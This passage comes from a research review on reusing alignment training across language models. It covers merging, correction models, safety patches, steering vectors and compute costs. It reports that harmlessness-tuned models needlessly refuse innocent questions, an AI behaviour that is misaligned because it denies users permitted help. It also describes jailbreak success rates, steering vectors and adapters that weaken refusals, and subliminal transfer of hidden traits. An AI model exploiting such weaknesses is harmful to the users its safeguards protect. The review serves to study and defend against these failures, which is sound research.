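| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 8.91 | 6.10 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | – | – |
| Target scores in the prompt | 6.60 | 4.55 | 9.26 | 6.69 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | – | – |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | – | – |
| MOC | – | – | 10.22 | 14.18 |

One model trained on many weightings scored highest in every column. MAESTRO led its best rival by 12% and 27%. It also took the fewest GPU hours to train, 9 compared with 102 for eleven separate RLHF runs, and its front was at least as good as theirs. MOC led by 10% on one pair of criteria and more than doubled the best rival's hypervolume on the other. MOC's comparison with RLHF is somewhat unfair, because RLHF had only five weightings to cover the front and the other methods had eleven. MOC's rewards followed the order of the preference weights perfectly, as did RLHF's, and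 those of rewarded soups came close.

These scores, and the effect of a user's weights, depend on what the reward models measure. At high weights on harmlessness, the models trained on Anthropic's data refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while another harmlessness model, which Lee and colleagues had kept out of training, penalised them. MAESTRO still had the best front when scored by the reward models kept out of training.

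He and colleagues also tested MOC on four random sets of weights that it had not trained on, and saw no obvious loss. This is a mild test, because training had covered every weighting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so a new weight such as 0.37 lies between two it had trained on. He and colleagues themselves call this interpolation.

Even this task can fail. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also puts the weights in the prompt. The model writes two answers, the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards counts as better, and DPO trains on the pair. In tests on Google's PaLM 2 models, this gave a wide, evenly spaced front. When Lee and colleagues tried the method on Llama-2-7B, the front stayed collapsed, with nearly the same behaviour at every weighting. They attribute this to using a smaller model and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.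 A model whose answers vary too little has little to learn from, because an answer that is better on both criteria wins at every weighting and the pair then carries no information about the weights.

A user may not know which weights to ask for, so *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose them for each prompt. But all of these methods need a reward model for every criterion during training, and none is evidence that criteria learned separately will work together.

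### Combining separately trained criteria

Rewarded soups, introduced in 2023, starts from specialists. Developers tune one copy of a model for each criterion and average the copies' weights in proportion to the preference weights. Because the preference weights add up to one, this is the same as adding a share of each weight difference to the starting model:

soup = starting model + w₁ × (first weight difference) + w₂ × (second weight difference) + …

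Suppose harmlessness training raises one weight in the network by 0.4 and leaves another unchanged, while helpfulness training lowers the first by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.4. An equal mixture averages these changes, so the first weight rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The second weight gets only half of the change that helpfulness training made. The changes to the first weight are also halved, and they partly cancel because they have opposite signs, which is called interference.

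Averaging works well only if the specialists are linearly connected, which is more likely when they share a starting model. Adding a criterion then takes only one new specialist for each receiving model, without changing the existing ones. For a developer with five models, a fifth criterion would take five training runs instead of the 50 that RLHF on a weighted sum would need.

The table above suggests that the loss from averaging depends on the criteria. In the MOC tests, rewarded soups came within 2% of RLHF on harmlessness and helpfulness, and within 10% on humour and helpfulness, although RLHF had fewer weightings, which probably hides part of the gap. MAESTRO beat rewarded soups by 20% on the first pair and 60% on the second. It also did better for the user each method serves worst. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest weighted reward across the eleven weightings was 0.76, compared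 with 0.29 for rewarded soups.

Gupta and colleagues also attribute the loss to each specialist's poor performance on the criterion it was not trained for, since a mixture of two specialists includes the weaknesses of both. Their soup of DPO-trained specialists reached the highest score on each criterion, but its compromises were worse than those of a single model trained on all weightings. Bone Soups addresses this by training each specialist on both criteria in unequal proportions, such as 70% and 30%. That raised the hypervolume in the MAESTRO tests, but the front collapsed at some mixtures, including the 60–40 split that the Bone Soups paper recommends.

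In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent interference by training the criteria one after another and keeping their updates in separate parts of the network's weight space. In the two-weight example, harmlessness training comes first and changes only the first weight, by +0.4. OrthAlign then removes the −0.2 change to the first weight from the helpfulness update and keeps the +0.4 change to the second, so each weight changes by +0.4 in total. Both criteria keep the gains on their own weights, but the helpfulness update loses its change to the first weight.

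In a real network, the important directions are combinations of many weights. OrthAlign finds them with singular value decomposition, which splits a weight difference into perpendicular directions and ranks them by size. The largest belong to the first criterion, and the next criterion may use only some of the smallest:

allowed update = Û Ûᵀ × (gradient of the new criterion's loss)

The columns of Û are the directions left free, and multiplying the gradient by ÛÛᵀ removes every part of it outside them. A direction that hardly matters now could start to matter once training enlarges it. OrthAlign therefore scales the smallest directions up to the average size of the largest ones, and frees as many as it can before the harmlessness reward changes by more than a set tolerance.

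Lin and colleagues also prove that a small update of this kind changes the safety score only by a term that grows with the square of the update's size. The proof assumes that the score curves upward in every direction, but a model just trained for safety is more likely to be near a peak, where the score curves downward and any step lowers it. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

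In the main test, the researchers aligned a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model to harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The table gives the Llama 3 results, in per cent, when the helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback. RS-DPO selects its training pairs from the model's own answers, and Knots is a more elaborate way of merging specialists.

| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness | Average |
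|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| Rewarded soups | 56.2 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 60.2 |
| Knots | 82.3 | 63.7 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| RS-DPO | 80.6 | 71.9 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Ordinary DPO gained almost no harmlessness, while OrthAlign kept a gain of 41 points and did about as well as DPO on the other two criteria. Rewarded soups gained only half as much helpfulness as DPO. Across both models and two datasets, OrthAlign's average was 3.0 to 5.8 points above the best rival's, much less than the 13.96% given in the abstract. Adding the same restriction to ordinary DPO on two criteria raised harmlessness from 71.2% to 93.8% and helpfulness from 60.2% to 65.7%, so much of the damage in ordinary training is avoidable.

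OrthAlign still requires a separate training run for each criterion on each model. It also cannot resolve conflicts between criteria. In the serial-killer example, the model must still either inform or refuse, even if the updates are fully separated. A trade-off also remained in a further experiment, where harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3% as Lin and colleagues freed more directions for helpfulness, while helpfulness barely changed.

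### Meeting a criterion that no training covered

MetaAligner tests new criteria most directly, because its correction model takes a description of each one as input. Yang and colleagues started with the version trained on UltraFeedback's four criteria (instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness) and added six others: "specific", "factual", "readable", "fair", "repeat" and "length". They used it to correct Llama2-Chat-70B's answers to 2,700 prompts, adding one new criterion to the instruction at a time until it listed all ten. GPT-4 then compared the results with the dataset's reference answers on each criterion.

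The 7B version reached an average win rate of 48.5% on the six new criteria, and the 13B version reached 61.25%. The 1.1B version improved most of them only slightly. With all ten criteria in the instruction, the 7B version's answers scored 14.25 points higher on the new criteria than the uncorrected answers, which implies that the uncorrected answers had a win rate of about 34%. Its gains included 25.2 points on "specific", 17.5 on "readable" and 14.5 on "factual". Win rates on the four trained criteria were generally higher than on the new ones, and they held up as the instruction included more criteria.

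Several of the new criteria largely overlap with the earlier ones. A more truthful answer will usually be more factual, and a more helpful answer is often more specific. Yang and colleagues' results show how closely such qualities are linked. When they told the 7B version to improve only instruction following, GPT-4 also gave the answers higher scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. A correction model that made answers better in general could therefore score higher on "specific" and "factual" without using the descriptions of those criteria.

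General improvement probably does not explain all the gains, because the win rate on a criterion typically jumped when its description was added to the instruction and then stayed up. The best evidence that the model used the descriptions is that adding "fair" made the 7B and 13B versions' answers fairer but less readable and less factual. General improvement alone would not explain that trade-off. On "length", which has little in common with the four trained criteria, the smaller versions did badly and only the 13B version did well. Following an unfamiliar description thus seems to depend on the underlying model's general ability, which is how Yang and colleagues explain the effect of size.

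Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, tested whether training on some criteria carries over to others without any description of them. They used ArmoRM, which scores answers on 19 criteria, and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on mixtures of a few of these scores. They then tested the model on five criteria, three of which (honesty, coherence and one labelled "ArmoRM") were not used in training.

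Their method prepares a model for preferences that differ from those in its training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the examples. Robust training minimises the worst average that could result if the mix of examples shifted by a limited amount. In one version, this means giving each example a weight proportional to

exp((its loss − average loss) / τ)

where a smaller τ puts more emphasis on the hardest examples. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and τ is 1, the harder one gets 88% of the weight. With τ = 2, it gets 73%.

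Models trained in the ordinary way did noticeably worse on the three untrained scores, and the robust versions recovered much of the loss. Sahu and Wells show these results only as radar charts for 128 prompts, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. The untrained scores are also closely related to the other two, correctness and helpfulness. If "ArmoRM" is the reward model's overall score, it partly contains them. More importantly, nobody asked the model for honesty or coherence. The test shows that robust training damages related qualities less than ordinary training does, which is useful, but a developer still cannot ask such a model for a new criterion.

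### Criteria that oppose the trained ones

Brevity is a harder case, because people who rate helpfulness tend to reward detail. Lee and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt, to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. The criteria in both new pairs conflict. On ordinary answers to the BeaverTails prompts, the reward models for humour and helpfulness ranked two answers in the same order only 36% of the time (50% would mean they were unrelated). For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figure was 26%.

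Given the same prompts, the retargeted model covered most of a front, with a range four to five times as wide as before this training. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned to act on a stated preference. But both pairs of criteria include helpfulness, and the humour model mostly rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations. A model could therefore score higher on "humour" just by learning to give less information as the weight on helpfulness fell. The experiment cannot distinguish this from understanding the new criterion.

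A better test would use a new criterion that has no overlap with the trained ones and ranks answers in the opposite order from the trained reward models. For MetaAligner, a developer could ask for one-sentence answers with no background. Comparing the model with and without the new description would show how much of the gain comes from the description. Comparing it with a general-purpose model given the same instruction would show whether the special training contributes anything, and comparing it with a model trained on the new criterion would show how far it falls short of full training. The judge should also score the answers on the original criteria, to show how much adding the new one lowers those scores.

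An even easier check is to reverse a description. If a correction model follows the word "specific", asking it for vaguer answers should lower the specificity score. If the score rises anyway, the model is improving answers the way it was trained to, regardless of the instruction.

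## Does safety survive the transfer?

A model can gain another model's skills without learning to refuse harmful requests as that model does. Safety needs to be tested separately, because a model can do well on every measure of helpfulness and still explain how to commit a crime.

### What a sufficient test measures

A sufficient test would measure four things:

- How often the model refuses harmful requests.
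- How often it refuses harmless ones. Without this figure, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score.
- How well it resists deliberate misuse, such as jailbreaks. In the delta learning experiments, models kept refusing openly unsafe requests but became easier to jailbreak.
- How much general ability it keeps. A model that writes only gibberish gives no harmful answers either.

The test would also compare these results with those of a natively aligned version of the same model, one that went through its own safety training. Comparing only with the untreated model shows whether the transfer helped, but not how much safety the developer lost by reusing earlier work.

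The table shows what the main transfer studies measured. A dash means that the main results include no such measure.

| Study | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | General ability | Natively aligned comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner | Harmlessness, judged by GPT-4 | – | Helpfulness, truthfulness, mathematics | Alpaca-7B only |
| MetaAligner | Harmlessness, judged by GPT-4 | – | Helpfulness and other criteria | Llama2-Chat-7B only |
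| PARM | Harmlessness, scored by a reward model | – | Helpfulness score | None for the 65B model |
| Copied Llama weight differences | – | – | Six tests | Llama 3.0 and 3.1 Instruct |
| Delta learning | Three tests | Three tests | 11 tests | Same model trained on the original data |

None of the five papers reports needless refusals separately in its main results. Harmlessness scores don't measure how often a model refuses, since they can rise when a model merely adds a warning to a dangerous answer.

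### Translating unsafe weights into safe ones

A developer who needs a medical model can download a LoRA adapter that someone else trained on medical data and add it to a base model. If the training data contained no refusals, the resulting model will answer most harmful requests. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such adapters by changing only their weights. Their method, NeWTral, is a neural network that takes the weights of an unsafe adapter as input and outputs the weights of a safer one.

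To train NeWTral, the researchers made about ten adapters for each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. They trained two versions of each adapter, one only on questions and answers from the field and one on the same data plus safety examples. NeWTral learned to turn the first version into the second. A developer can apply it to a new adapter without further data or training.

NeWTral combines two translators. The light one changes an adapter only a little and preserves its knowledge, but leaves more harmful behaviour. The strong one moves all adapters towards nearly the same weights, whatever their field, and cost the models 23 points of accuracy on average. A small network therefore chooses a mixture for each weight matrix:

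new weights = (1 − g) × light translation + g × strong translation

It sets g, a number between 0 and 1, from simple statistics of the matrix, such as the mean and variance of its entries. In one model, g had a correlation of 0.85 with how much safety training had changed each matrix.

Arazzi and colleagues tested seven base models on 1,760 prompts each, some harmful and some harmless questions from the eight fields. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, averaged over three automatic judges. The last column gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on the harmless questions.

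| Base model | Untreated adapter | After NeWTral | Trained with safety data | Accuracy change after NeWTral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 7.4% | 0.3% | −8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4% | 10.4% | 0.4% | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 16.6% | 7.1% | −0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.3% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.9% | 7.5% | 0.1% | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.3% | 20.6% | 0.2% | −0.6 |
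| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.6% | 22.9% | 1.4% | −8.1 |
| Mean | 69.8% | 13.3% | 1.4% | −3.7 |

NeWTral removed most of the harmful answers, but the models it treated still gave almost ten times as many as models trained with safety data. The gap was widest for the two largest models. Training with safety data lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on average, and NeWTral lowered it only slightly more.

Earlier repair methods, which correct every adapter using the same safety direction or small set of directions, did much worse. Three of them removed between 14% and 25% of the initial attack success, compared with 85% for NeWTral. Arazzi and colleagues explain this by comparing the changes that safety training made to adapters from different fields. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the similarity between fields averaged only 0.03, so the change that made a medical adapter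 safe was almost unrelated to the one that made a legal adapter safe.

The treated models also became harder to jailbreak. One automated jailbreak method's success rate fell from 72% to 28%, and another's fell from 89% to 33%. The models answered ordinary harmless questions about as often as before, but this is an easy test of needless refusal because it leaves out harmless questions that sound dangerous.

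Results were weaker on adapters from outside the laboratory. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from a public website, some built to remove refusals. Treatment lowered the share of coherent, harmful answers from 49% to 35%. It improved 12 adapters and made two slightly worse. Across 1,000 harmful prompts, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful. An adapter designed to defeat the translator can almost completely undo its effect.

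NeWTral can be reused across adapters but not across base models. Its translator depends on the shapes and values of one model's weights, so a developer with five base models would need five translators and a new set of paired adapters for each.

### One safety patch for each base model

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a related problem, since a customer's data can remove refusals that the model already had. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a safety patch for this case. The patch is a single LoRA adapter that the company adds to every customer's version of the same model:

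deployed model = customer's model + patch

The company trains the patch before seeing any customer's data, alternating between two steps. In the first, it fine-tunes a copy of the model a little further on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, which gradually weakens the copy's refusals. In the second, it holds that copy fixed and adjusts the patch so that the patched copy refuses harmful requests and still does ordinary tasks. The patch therefore learns to work on many damaged versions of the model.

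This variety made the patch much more effective. In one test, the unpatched model answered 10% of harmful requests safely. The figure was 16% with a patch trained only on the original model, 9% with one trained only on the most damaged copy, and 100% with the full method. A safety change that works on one version of a model may therefore do almost nothing for another, unless the change was trained to handle the differences between them.

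Li and colleagues tested the patch on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, using harmful, ordinary and mixed customer data. An older method, SafeDelta, also gave at least 98% safe answers on all the mixed data. But on one mixture, SafeDelta cut the model's accuracy in grade-school math from 40% to 2%, while TRACE left it at 40%.

The table compares the two studies' results on each part of a sufficient test. Lower safety figures are better in the study that counts harmful answers, and higher figures are better in the one that counts safe answers.

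| Measure | NeWTral | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Harmful answers fell from 70% to 13% | Safe answers rose from between 1% and 20% to between 94% and 100% |
| Needless refusal | No increase on ordinary questions | Borderline questions left to future work |
| Jailbreaks | Succeeded 28% to 33% of the time | Left to future work |
| General ability | 3.7 points lower | Within 1.7 points on customers' tasks, 0.3 points lower on a knowledge test |
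| Comparison | Same adapter trained with safety data | Same model without the patch |

TRACE has the better headline results, but on an easier test. Its harmful requests were explicit, and its patch learned to answer them all with the same refusal sentence. That could make a model refuse borderline questions too, which the knowledge test would not reveal. TRACE's models also started out aligned, so the patch may only have had to restore refusals that fine-tuning had suppressed, whereas NeWTral's base models had no refusals to restore.

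Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no fixed direction can make every adapter safe, but their measurements show only that ordinary safety training produces a different change for each adapter. A broader change might still work for all of them. TRACE searches for such a change directly, and a fixed patch worked on all of its models. Both methods still have to start again for each base model.

### Steering vectors that weaken refusals

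Reusing a steering vector can also damage safety when the vector targets an unrelated trait. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and agreeing with the user on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks added, some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

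A vector's effect depended on its overlap with the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. A vector's purpose predicted its effect poorly. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models safer, and one for opposing LGBTQ rights made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

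Suppose a model has two activations and its refusal direction r is (0, 1). The steering vector v = (0.8, −0.6) has an overlap of −0.6 with it, so it pushes the model away from refusing while it changes the intended trait. Subtracting the overlap removes that push:

cleaned vector = v − (r · v) × r

Here r · v is the overlap, and r has length one. The cleaned vector in the example is (0.8, 0).

In five of the six models, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation among vectors in how much they changed the success of one simple jailbreak, but it explained almost none in the smallest model. Among the other Qwen models, the same amount of overlap had a larger effect in larger models. But removing the overlapping part of the vector reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. So the overlap is a good warning sign, but it accounts for only part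 of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the part that was removed.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) therefore learned which direction to remove from the vector. Their method, CAST, searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, subject to two limits. The cleaned vector must still have nearly the intended effect, and the model must not refuse harmless requests more often. If a vector breaks one of these limits during training, CAST gives that limit more weight.

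The table shows average attack success rates for vectors that made models more self-aware, more power-seeking or more corrigible (willing to accept correction). The tests covered plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not in CAST's training data.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
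| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed (CAST) | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

CAST removed most or all of the added risk in every model. The cleaned vectors' effect averaged between 88% and 113% of the original. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for one vector, attack success fell slightly further, but these refusals rose by 50 points.

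Neither study transferred a vector between models. Each model has its own refusal direction, and a linear map between two models does not necessarily preserve a vector's overlap with that direction. A vector that is harmless in its original model could therefore weaken refusals in the receiving model. Checking the overlap in the receiving model takes little compute, but results from the smallest Qwen model show that this check cannot replace testing whether the model still refuses.

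### The same training on different models

Retraining each model on the same data avoids these problems with weights and activations, but it does not guarantee that the models will be equally safe. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and continued pretraining each on a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages or harmful scenarios with criticism of unsafe answers. This added only about 1% to the earlier pretraining. They then trained all six on the same examples of good answers, including refusals.

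At that point the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then trained them all with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset mostly about helpfulness. The web-text copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points, and the safety-text copy's fell by 24. The gap also appeared when the two copies were trained with reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors. They learned the task equally well, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 17 points and the safety-text copy's fell by 6.

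Most of the protection disappeared when more web text followed the safety text. The protection also shrank as the stretch of safety text became a smaller share of pretraining, from about 9 points at 1% to 3 points at 0.1% and close to zero at 0.01%. For a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, and Lu and colleagues did not test a stretch that long.

The protected model was not clearly safer. It also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that checked both models' answers for harm found at most a weak difference. The experiment's evidence that later training affects similar models differently is stronger than its evidence that safety text is the remedy. Two models with equal refusal rates may end up with different rates after a developer trains them on the same preference data.

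Larger differences appear between model families. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with each of three methods: imitation of good answers, imitation of answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method like DPO that does not need a separate copy of the starting model. The table gives attack success on two sets of prompts and the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model refused.

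| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Imitation with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
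| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Imitation with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

After training with reasoning, StrongREJECT attacks succeeded about as often against Llama as against Gemma, but Llama refused 43% of the harmless questions and Gemma less than 1%. A developer who had tested the recipe only on Gemma would have expected almost no such refusals from Llama. In nearly every case, attacks succeeded least often against models trained with ORPO, but that may be partly because of its data. ORPO used about 11,000 pairs of answers to safety prompts, while the other two methods used 4,000 safety examples mixed with 16,000 ordinary ones.

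### Merged models and diluted refusals

Whether safety survives merging depends on which models the developer merges. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merging pairs of fine-tuned models that already refused harmful requests produced models that still refused almost all of them. This is the easiest case, because both models in each pair had learned to refuse, and the test used only direct requests.

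Merging an aligned model with one that has no safety training is riskier. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic writing fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, so merging affected the models' behavior more than their knowledge.

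Developers also use merging to repair safety, much as TRACE does. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model's safety may vary with its capabilities. An average safety score could therefore hide weak refusals in the areas where the merged model is most capable.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reused training data can pass on traits of the model that produced it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats as well, although the data never mentioned them. The effect, called subliminal learning, appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

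A filter that checks the data for bad content would miss an unsafe trait just as it misses a harmless preference for cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so even a test for the teacher's known faults may not be enough.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. This fits what happens with copied weight differences. When both start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs can also move its weights toward the teacher's. Using an unrelated teacher does not fully prevent the effect, however, since later work found transfer between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

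A shared lineage helps with copied weights and, in some experiments, with reward models, but it also makes hidden traits more likely to pass on. The risk is greatest when developers train specialists from one base model and then use them to teach another copy of it. They would need to test the specialists for unwanted traits as well as read the data the specialists produce. Preference data from another model family, such as the Qwen answers used to train a Llama-based model in the delta learning experiments, carries less of this risk.

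### Whether a separate layer keeps the model's safeguards

Supporters of correction models and guided decoding can reply that their methods avoid most of this because they leave the receiving model's weights unchanged. On this view, the model keeps whatever safety training it had, and the extra layer can only add to it.

The first half of the reply is true, but the second does not follow. Steering vectors also leave the weights unchanged, yet they weakened refusals by changing the activations that those weights produce. A guide can weaken refusals by changing probabilities. Suppose the receiving model would begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time, and a guide trained for helpfulness gives refusing a probability of only 5%. GenARM's rule with β = 1 multiplies the two models' probabilities, so both options have the same product, 0.95 × 0.05, and the chance of a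 refusal falls to 50%. PARM's tests could not detect such a loss in Alpaca because it had no safety training.

A correction model receives another model's refusal as text and can rewrite it. Correction made answers more harmless in most cases, but the smallest MetaAligner made Claude 3 Sonnet's answers slightly less harmless. The risk of losing a refusal is probably highest when the instruction asks only for more helpfulness, because the correction model may then treat the refusal as a fault.

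The reply works better for a layer that can only block answers, such as a safety classifier. Even when it makes mistakes, it cannot turn a refusal into a harmful answer, but it does add needless refusals. If the model refuses 5% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 5% of the remaining answers, almost 10% of harmless requests go unanswered. If the model answers 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses a fifth of those answers, 2% of harmful requests get through. That figure assumes that the classifier misses the same share of every kind of harmful answer. If the requests that get past the model are also the hardest for the classifier to recognise, more will get through, so developers have to test the two together.

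## Is reuse cheaper once running costs are counted?

Studies of reuse mostly report how much training it saves. But training happens once, and some forms of reuse replace it with extra computation for every answer. Whether these forms save computation overall depends on how many models share the reused part and how many answers those models generate.

Every form of reuse saves human labels, and none removes the need to test each resulting model for safety. The forms differ in their other costs:

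| Form of reuse | Training compute | Extra compute per answer | Delay | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction model | One run for all models | A second model reads and rewrites the answer | The user waits for the whole first answer | A second model |
| Guide | One run for all models with the same vocabulary | A second model runs at every word | Every word takes longer | A second model |
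| Weight difference | Almost none | None | None | None |
| Steering vector | A map for each model | Almost none | Almost none | One vector |
| Criteria, data and judges | A full run for each model | None | None | None |

A shared layer can even increase safety testing. If five receiving models use one correction model, a developer who updates the correction model has to retest all five combinations. If the five models were trained separately, updating one would require retesting only that one.

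Memory also matters for anyone with few processors. At two bytes per weight, a 7B correction model takes up 14 gigabytes. The trained part of PARM's smaller guide has only 1.53 million parameters, or about 3 megabytes, but the 1.1B model it modifies must also stay in memory.

### MetaAligner's saving in training

Yang and colleagues report that MetaAligner saves up to 93.63% of GPU training hours, where a GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. This figure compares their smallest correction model, which took 120.48 GPU hours, with the most compute-intensive alternative, RLHF on a weighted sum, which took 1,892.3.

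The saving looks very different for the 7B version, which took 242.68 hours. The table compares this version with three ways of training Llama2-Chat-7B itself. The hours cover two datasets, and the figures for ten models assume that each one takes as long to train as the first.

| Method replaced | Hours for one model | Saved by MetaAligner-7B | Hours for ten models | Saved by MetaAligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
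| RLHF on a weighted sum | 1,892.3 | 87.2% | 18,923 | 98.7% |
| Multi-objective DPO (a variant) | 405.9 | 40.2% | 4,059 | 94.0% |
| Target scores in the prompt | 247.34 | 1.9% | 2,473.4 | 90.2% |

The time saved by using a correction model depends on sharing it across models. For a single model, MetaAligner-7B saves almost no time compared with putting target scores in the prompt, and the 13B version takes 63% longer. For ten models, the 13B version takes 84% less time.

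The RLHF figures somewhat overstate the saving. They include training seven reward models, which a developer could train once and use for all ten language models. MetaAligner's labels for three of the same criteria came from reward models that others had already trained. The reward models in the RLHF runs were small, so they probably make up only a minor part of the total.

The RLHF runs also gave every criterion equal weight. MetaAligner could not directly replace runs with other weights, because it takes a list of criteria without weights. Putting target scores in the prompt does allow the criteria to be weighted differently, and this method takes about as long to train as MetaAligner-7B.

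Ji and colleagues make a similar claim for Aligner. They estimate that aligning a 7B model with DPO takes 1.125 times the resources of training Aligner-7B, and aligning it with RLHF takes 2.25 times. For a 70B model, the ratios are 11.25 and 22.5. They assume that RLHF uses four models of equal size: the model in training, its starting version, a reward model and a critic, which estimates future rewards.

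These ratios grow exactly in proportion to the size of the receiving model, so they appear to be calculated from model sizes, not measured in timed runs. Reward models can be much smaller than the models they train, which would lower the RLHF ratio. But RLHF is slow because the model has to write new answers throughout training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, RLHF took eight times as many GPU hours as Aligner-7B, though the RLHF total included the reward models and an earlier round of fine-tuning.

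### What a correction adds to each answer

The compute needed to write a word is roughly proportional to the size of the model. If a 7B correction model rewrites an answer at equal length, it adds about 10% to the compute used by a 70B model and about 100% to that used by a 7B model. A 1.1B correction model would add 1.6% and 16%, respectively.

These figures leave out the arithmetic the correction model does to read the original answer, which is about as much per word as writing takes. Including it would raise the 7B model's share to about 20% and 200%. The effect on time and price is smaller, because a model can read many words at once but has to write them one after another.

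The cost also depends on the length of the corrected answer. Aligner shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's answers from an average of 286 to 210 (in the paper's unit of length), so a 7B correction model would add 7.4% to the cost of writing them, instead of the 10% it would add if their length stayed the same. It lengthened GPT-4's answers from 80 to 128, which would raise the cost of correcting them by about 60%.

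Correction looks more compute-efficient when the alternative is a larger model. Ji and colleagues found that Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B did better than Llama2-13B-Chat, using about as much compute to generate text. Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat, using about 37% of the compute. Correction also takes less compute than having a 70B model revise its own answers, which needs no training but requires the model to write everything twice.

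The delay is harder to avoid. Most chat interfaces show an answer as the model writes it, but a correction model that works on complete answers cannot start until the receiving model has finished, and the user sees nothing in the meantime. Ji and colleagues found that Aligner runs at about the same speed as Llama 2 Chat models of equal size, so correcting a 7B model with a 7B Aligner roughly doubles the total time. Stream Aligner corrects sentence by sentence, which lets the user start reading sooner.

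### When the training saving runs out

The break-even point is the number of answers at which the extra running cost has used up the training saving:

break-even answers = GPU hours saved in training × answers corrected per GPU hour

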